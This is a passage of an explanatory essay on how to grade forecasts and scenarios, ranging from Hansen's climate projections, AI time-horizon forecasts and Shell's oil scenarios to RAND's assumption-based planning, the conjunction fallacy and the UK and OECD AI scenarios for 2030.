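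The uncorrected score is the relevant one for people who used the projections, because they had to act without the correction. A city that built its flood defenses for Scenario A prepared for too much warming, even if the physics was good. Hospitals most needed warning of Delta and Omicron, but the hub's evaluation excludes the weeks after those variants became dominant if the scenarios had not anticipated them.

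A grader can test the scenarios separately, as the hub did when it checked whether what happened fell within their range, but a wide enough range would pass this test whatever happened. A stricter test would need a probability for each scenario, which the hub did not give. Hansen's team only called Scenario B the most plausible.

### AI forecasts that a grader could correct

Some AI forecasts come from models with numerical inputs, and one of them closely resembles the climate case. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, forecast METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, known as its time horizon. They argue that its growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of the computing power that developers use for research and training:

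Future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

The ratio in brackets plays the same role as warming per unit of forcing. When the three researchers entered OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028, the projected date for AI to complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate moved from 2029 to 2033. Their website lets anyone enter a different path for computing power.

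Suppose a forecaster assumes that computing power will quadruple every year and therefore predicts that the horizon will double every seven months, growing about elevenfold over two years. If computing power only doubles each year, its logarithmic growth rate is half as high, so the horizon should double every 14 months and grow by a factor of 3.3 over the same period. If it does, the forecaster's model linking computing power to the horizon was right, even though the published forecast was too high by a factor of more than three.

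A grader would have to measure the real input, which others have begun to do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts annual growth in computing spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Those totals may include spending on the chips that serve customers, which the model leaves out, so a grader would need to adjust them.

Conditions are harder to check when they have no numerical threshold. Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power, rather than research labor, limits the discovery of better algorithms. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research improve AI faster and faster without extra chips. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI accounted for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which suggests that the assumption may be starting to fail. Adjusting the forecast for computing power would not correct for that, and nobody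 has said how much AI help with research would void the forecast.

Models that forecast when AI will match humans can be rerun too, including the AI Futures Model and the earlier ones that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) summarizes. The best-known early example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain and when developers could afford it. Her central estimate was around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the apparent error to one input. She assumed better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but later measurements put the gain at about 200%.

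The pace of algorithmic progress was one of the four main things Cotra's report set out to estimate, so it was part of her forecast, not a condition of it. Her defenders therefore cannot use it as an excuse in the way that Hansen's can use the Montreal Protocol. Rerunning the model is still useful for finding out which part went wrong.

Astral Codex Ten also reports that John Crox reran a later version of the model with newer data and got 2030. The measured growth rates moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox's higher estimate of how much AI research existing systems could already automate. The new date agrees with what many forecasters now expect, but there is no outcome to check it against. Hausfather and colleagues, by contrast, could compare their corrected figures with measured temperatures.

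A bare probability of catastrophe, such as Amodei's, meets none of these requirements, because it has no published inputs for a grader to replace. The forecasts that LEAP collected for slow and rapid progress partly meet them. A grader can pick the scenario closer to what happened, as the hub's evaluators did, but can't work out what the panel would have forecast for a world halfway between the two.

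A published model is not enough to grade a forecast either. Anyone could rerun the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* with the pause that took place, but nobody knows how to measure actual hazard levels.

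## Scenario planning and the listing of assumptions

Climate scientists could look up real emissions and epidemiologists could look up vaccination rates, but planners often face conditions that nobody can measure or forecast well, such as whether a foreign government will change its policy. Some planners write scenarios, which are stories about several possible futures, and check their plans against each one. Others start with the plan, list the assumptions it depends on, and watch for signs that one is failing.

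### Shell's scenarios

Until the early 1970s the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell planned with six-year forecasts that projected existing trends forward. Its former planning head, Pierre Wack (1985), argues in *Scenarios* that such forecasts are dangerous because they are usually right. They are built on the assumption that tomorrow's world will be much like today's, so they fail when the world changes and managers most need them. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast of five prominent economic forecasters was for the US economy to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

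Wack's team at Shell tried to separate what was already certain from what was not. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows about it can predict that towns downstream will flood within days. The team looked for similar certainties in the oil market by studying each exporting country's reserves and its ability to spend more money. No country had plenty of both. The countries that could pump much more oil had no use for the extra revenue, so they would do better to leave the oil in the ground. The team concluded that a shortage and a steep price rise were coming, though they did not know when.

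In September 1972 Wack's team showed Shell's top management two families of scenarios. In one, an oil supply disruption came in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. The other described what would have to happen for business to continue as usual, and included a scenario the team called "three-miracles". The first miracle was that explorers would find enough oil everywhere at once. Shell's exploration staff gave this a 30% chance in each oil province, but only a very small chance in all of them. If there were three independent provinces, for example, the chance of success in all three would be 0.3³, or 2.7%. The other two miracles were that producers would pump as much as consumers wanted and that no war or accident would interrupt supply. Managers who expected steady growth had been assuming all three without saying so.

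The disruption came in the autumn of 1973. Wack's team predicted the direction correctly but missed the date by about two years. Nobody can say how good the forecast was, because it gave no probability for any date. The account is also Wack's own, though he admits that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers acted on the scenarios.

### Why planners leave out probabilities

Wack wanted to change how managers pictured the world, and thought numbers would not do it. Likewise, according to a 2013 article in Harvard Business Review, Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction. Planners also worry that managers who see percentages will prepare for the most likely future and forget the others. Some planners believe any percentage would be invented. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) argues that calculating probabilities cannot remove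 the uncertainty when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown.

These are good reasons not to present a guess as a measurement. But a planner can't avoid probabilities altogether unless the same plan is best in every scenario. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, points out that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so somebody has to decide which scenarios are more likely. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion now to avoid a $20 billion loss in one scenario. If it cares only about the expected cost, it should pay when that scenario has more than a 5% chance, and it has to decide whether to pay even if the minister refuses to give a probability.

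### Assumption-based planning

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND developed for the US Army. The first of its five steps is to list the plan's assumptions, meaning the assertions about the future that the plan relies on. An assumption is important if the planners would have to change the plan significantly without it. Dewar called such assumptions "load-bearing" in a 2002 book with the same title.

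Many of the assumptions behind a plan are unwritten. RAND's researchers found 23 assumptions behind a draft Army doctrine, and the Army had written down 15 of them. When the researchers looked again at nine they had published as examples, only the unwritten ones seemed important. One was that American long-range weapons would work against future enemies. A planner can look for unwritten assumptions by asking what would have to be true for each choice in the plan to be right. A plan that never discusses what to do if something goes wrong may also rest on an unwritten assumption.

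The second step is to find which important assumptions could plausibly fail before the planning period ends. RAND wanted its experts to think beyond current trends, so it asked them to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before they had to work out what the Army's job now was. Their questions, such as whether the United States was still acting as the world's policeman, showed which changes they thought would matter.

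Next, the planners choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is becoming more or less likely to fail. A good signpost is clear and hard to fake. One United Nations peacekeeping mission, for instance, would be weak evidence that the UN was replacing the United States as the world's policeman, so the planners have to judge how many missions would be enough.

The last two steps are to plan shaping actions, which are meant to control whether an assumption fails, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Dewar and colleagues give an example from Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract natural gas. Shell was assuming that gas prices would stay high, but they might fall if relations with the Soviet Union improved and European countries dropped an informal 35% limit on the Soviet share of their gas market. Shell's planners watched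 for the rise of Soviet reformers on a list that included Mikhail Gorbachev. Shell hedged by working to make the platform cheaper, and it researched a cleaner gasoline that it could sell for more as a shaping action against falling fuel prices.

Planners do not have the resources to take every action at once. They can delay an action if a signpost would give enough warning for the action to work, or if the action would still work after the assumption had failed. Otherwise they should consider acting now.

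Dewar and colleagues concede that no short-term result can prove a planning method works. They judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. This is a weak test, because people can like a method that doesn't help them.

### An example: testing models before release

Suppose a forecaster says that the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2030 will stay low because labs test their models before release. Testing keeps the risk low only if several other, unstated conditions are also true.

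| Assumption | Signpost | Effect if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tests detect dangerous abilities | Outsiders find a dangerous ability that a developer's tests missed | Passing the tests is no longer good evidence that a model is safe |
| Models cause no serious harm before release | A model in internal use causes a serious incident | Even accurate tests can come too late |
| Companies act on bad results | A company releases a model that exceeds its own danger limit | The company knows about the danger, but the public still faces it |
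| Every capable developer tests | An untested open model matches one that needed special safeguards | Testing by the leading companies leaves much of the risk in place |

All four assumptions could plausibly fail by 2030. The Government Office for Science suggests that officials plan for the first to fail, with agreed checks not working because nobody can evaluate a general intelligence across all its uses. The second is doubtful because companies use models internally before releasing them, as Anthropic did for six weeks with Mythos Preview. Competition makes the third less likely to hold. The fourth matters more when open models are close to the best closed ones, and in December 2026 Raschka put the gap at about three months.

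A law requiring companies to test models before internal use would be a shaping action for the second assumption. A law requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers would be a hedge against the fourth, because it could stop some attackers whatever AI they used. If the first warning is a dangerous ability in a closed model, an open model might have the same ability about three months later. Few governments could pass and enforce a screening law in that time, so governments should not wait for the signpost.

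RAND designed the method for plans, which people can revise when an assumption fails. To grade a forecast, a grader needs the original version, so the forecaster should also write down how likely the assumptions are to hold and what the risk would be if they didn't. Suppose each of the four has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all four hold is:

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

If the risk is 0.5% when they all hold and 5% otherwise, the unconditional risk is:

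0.41 × 0.5% + 0.59 × 5% ≈ 3.2%

The forecaster who publishes 0.5% has described a world that is less likely than not, although each of the four assumptions looked fairly safe. The chance that all four hold would be higher than 41% if one cause, such as a race between companies, could break several of them together.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

People often misjudge the probability of combined events. In experiments published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction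 fallacy.

Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. At a 1982 forecasting conference, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 analysts about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would completely suspend relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, though an added condition cannot raise the true probability.

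Each detail added to a scenario makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to come true in full. A reader may still come away believing in the whole sequence, which is a serious problem for scenarios, including long ones like AI 2027.

Scenario planners can reply that the experiment does not show which group of analysts was wrong. Perhaps the analysts who gave 0.14% had overlooked Poland, and the story reminded the others of a real danger. If so, the detail improved the second group's judgment of the risk, and scenarios are meant to help people find dangers they have overlooked.

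Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* includes evidence that stories also inflate estimates. Experts who worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan raised their probabilities for so many possibilities that the totals for mutually exclusive outcomes came to well over 100%. The foxes, usually his better forecasters, were more affected than the hedgehogs, probably because they found it easier to imagine many different futures. An organizer who uses scenarios to find neglected risks should therefore ask for probabilities afterward and make sure they add up to 100%.

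Graders cannot score a scenario that has no probability. Its writers can take credit if it comes true and say it was never a prediction if it doesn't.

### Attaching forecasting questions to scenarios

In "A Better Crystal Ball", a 2020 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with forecasting. Planners would imagine several distant futures and, for each, write a group of questions that resolve soon, to serve as signposts. The answers would suggest whether that future was approaching. Forecasters would give each question a probability, which graders could score.

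Take two scenarios for AI testing, one in which tests catch most dangerous abilities and one in which they miss many. Suppose a planner gives the second a 30% chance. One question might be whether outsiders will find a dangerous ability that a developer's tests missed within the next year. The planner thinks this has a 20% chance if tests work well and a 60% chance if they don't. The forecast for the question should then be:

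0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 32%

If outsiders do find such an ability, Bayes' rule raises the chance of the bad scenario from 30% to 56%. If they don't, it falls to about 18%. The planner can also update this estimate before the year is over. If a group of good forecasters puts the chance of such a finding at 44%, and the planner trusts both the group and the 20% and 60% figures, the planner should already put the chance of the bad scenario at 60%.

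The link between the question and the scenario is the weak point. The outcome can test the 32%, but a single answer provides little evidence about whether 20% and 60% were right. The calculation also requires scenarios that exclude each other and cover every possibility, and planners often deliberately write scenarios that overlap.

Scoblic and Tetlock argued for their method but did not run a controlled test of it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tried a similar approach on Foretell, a forecasting site it opened in 2020. Foretell showed that an organization could collect such forecasts, but not that they led to better plans. A proper test would give some planning teams scenarios alone and others the same scenarios with forecasting questions, then compare the teams' later forecasts and decisions.

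The closest evidence on AI risk comes from the conditional trees study, where superforecasters expected to learn little about extinction from even the best question resolving by 2030. Forecasters can probably use short-term questions to learn which way AI is heading sooner than they can learn how dangerous it is.

### Official scenarios for AI

The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* came out in April 2025, although the Government Office for Science had developed its scenarios in 2023. The office chose two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, not the five they thought most likely.

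The office's updated set, from June 2026, varies six conditions: AI capability, who has access to it, security, adoption, job losses, and international cooperation. The likelihood of each scenario is outside its scope. The set also explicitly excludes UK government policy interventions, so that departments can test their own policies against the scenarios.

It does not follow that exclusion strictly. In one scenario, called Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes countries have agreed on shared safety standards for the most capable systems. The UK is one of the Five Eyes, so its government must have done something to reach that agreement. An official who used the scenario to test whether the UK should join such an agreement would be assuming that the UK had already joined.

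Other conditions stay fixed across all five scenarios. Even the lowest capability score means AI substantially better than in 2026, so officials cannot use the set to examine a halt in development, whether technical or deliberate. Strategic competition also continues in every scenario. The only scenario in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also has an arms race, little cooperation and very poor security. A reader could easily conclude that rapid progress causes the danger, when the race might be responsible for much of it. A sixth scenario, with equally rapid progress but good cooperation, would help separate the two.

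In February 2026 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a set of scenarios that differ mainly in the pace of AI progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It assigns no probabilities, but it reports that the experts consulted mostly expected something like the two middle scenarios.

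The OECD scenarios leave open why progress changes speed. Progress might stall because existing methods reach their limits, investors withdraw, or governments stop development. LEAP's slow scenario had the same ambiguity. A forecaster who assigns a low risk if progress stalls might be assuming a technical limit that nobody can get past, or a ban that a secret project could break.

Neither the OECD nor the Government Office for Science provides a list of signposts, though the British report asks readers how they would know which future was approaching and what they would need to measure. Both sets of scenarios contain details that could be used as signposts. For example, Hobbs and colleagues estimate that AI's time horizon for software tasks in 2030, at a 50% success rate, will be 4 hours if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows, 24 days if it continues and over a month if it accelerates.

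The OECD paper's stalled scenario was already out of date for software when it was published in February 2026. Hobbs and colleagues had used information only up to October 2025, and the Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that AI could complete 12-hour software tasks by the month of publication. The scenario also covers robots and social skills, where progress could still stop. A government that gave the paper's four scenarios equal attention would have devoted a quarter of its effort to a future that had partly been ruled out.

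One signpost in the British set is the gap between open and closed models. In the scenario called Transformation Economy, open models trail by around 18 months in 2030, while in Open Frontier the gap has narrowed significantly. Forecasters could estimate the gap for the end of each year, and graders could start scoring those estimates long before 2030. If the gap stayed near Raschka's three months, Transformation Economy would look less likely, at least in that respect.

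Users of scenarios can add their own fixed conditions. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios, it treated high AI capability as certain and used only the three scenarios that include it. The department stated this choice openly, reasoning that what mattered was how the health system would use advanced AI. But it did not test its plans against either scenario in which progress slows.
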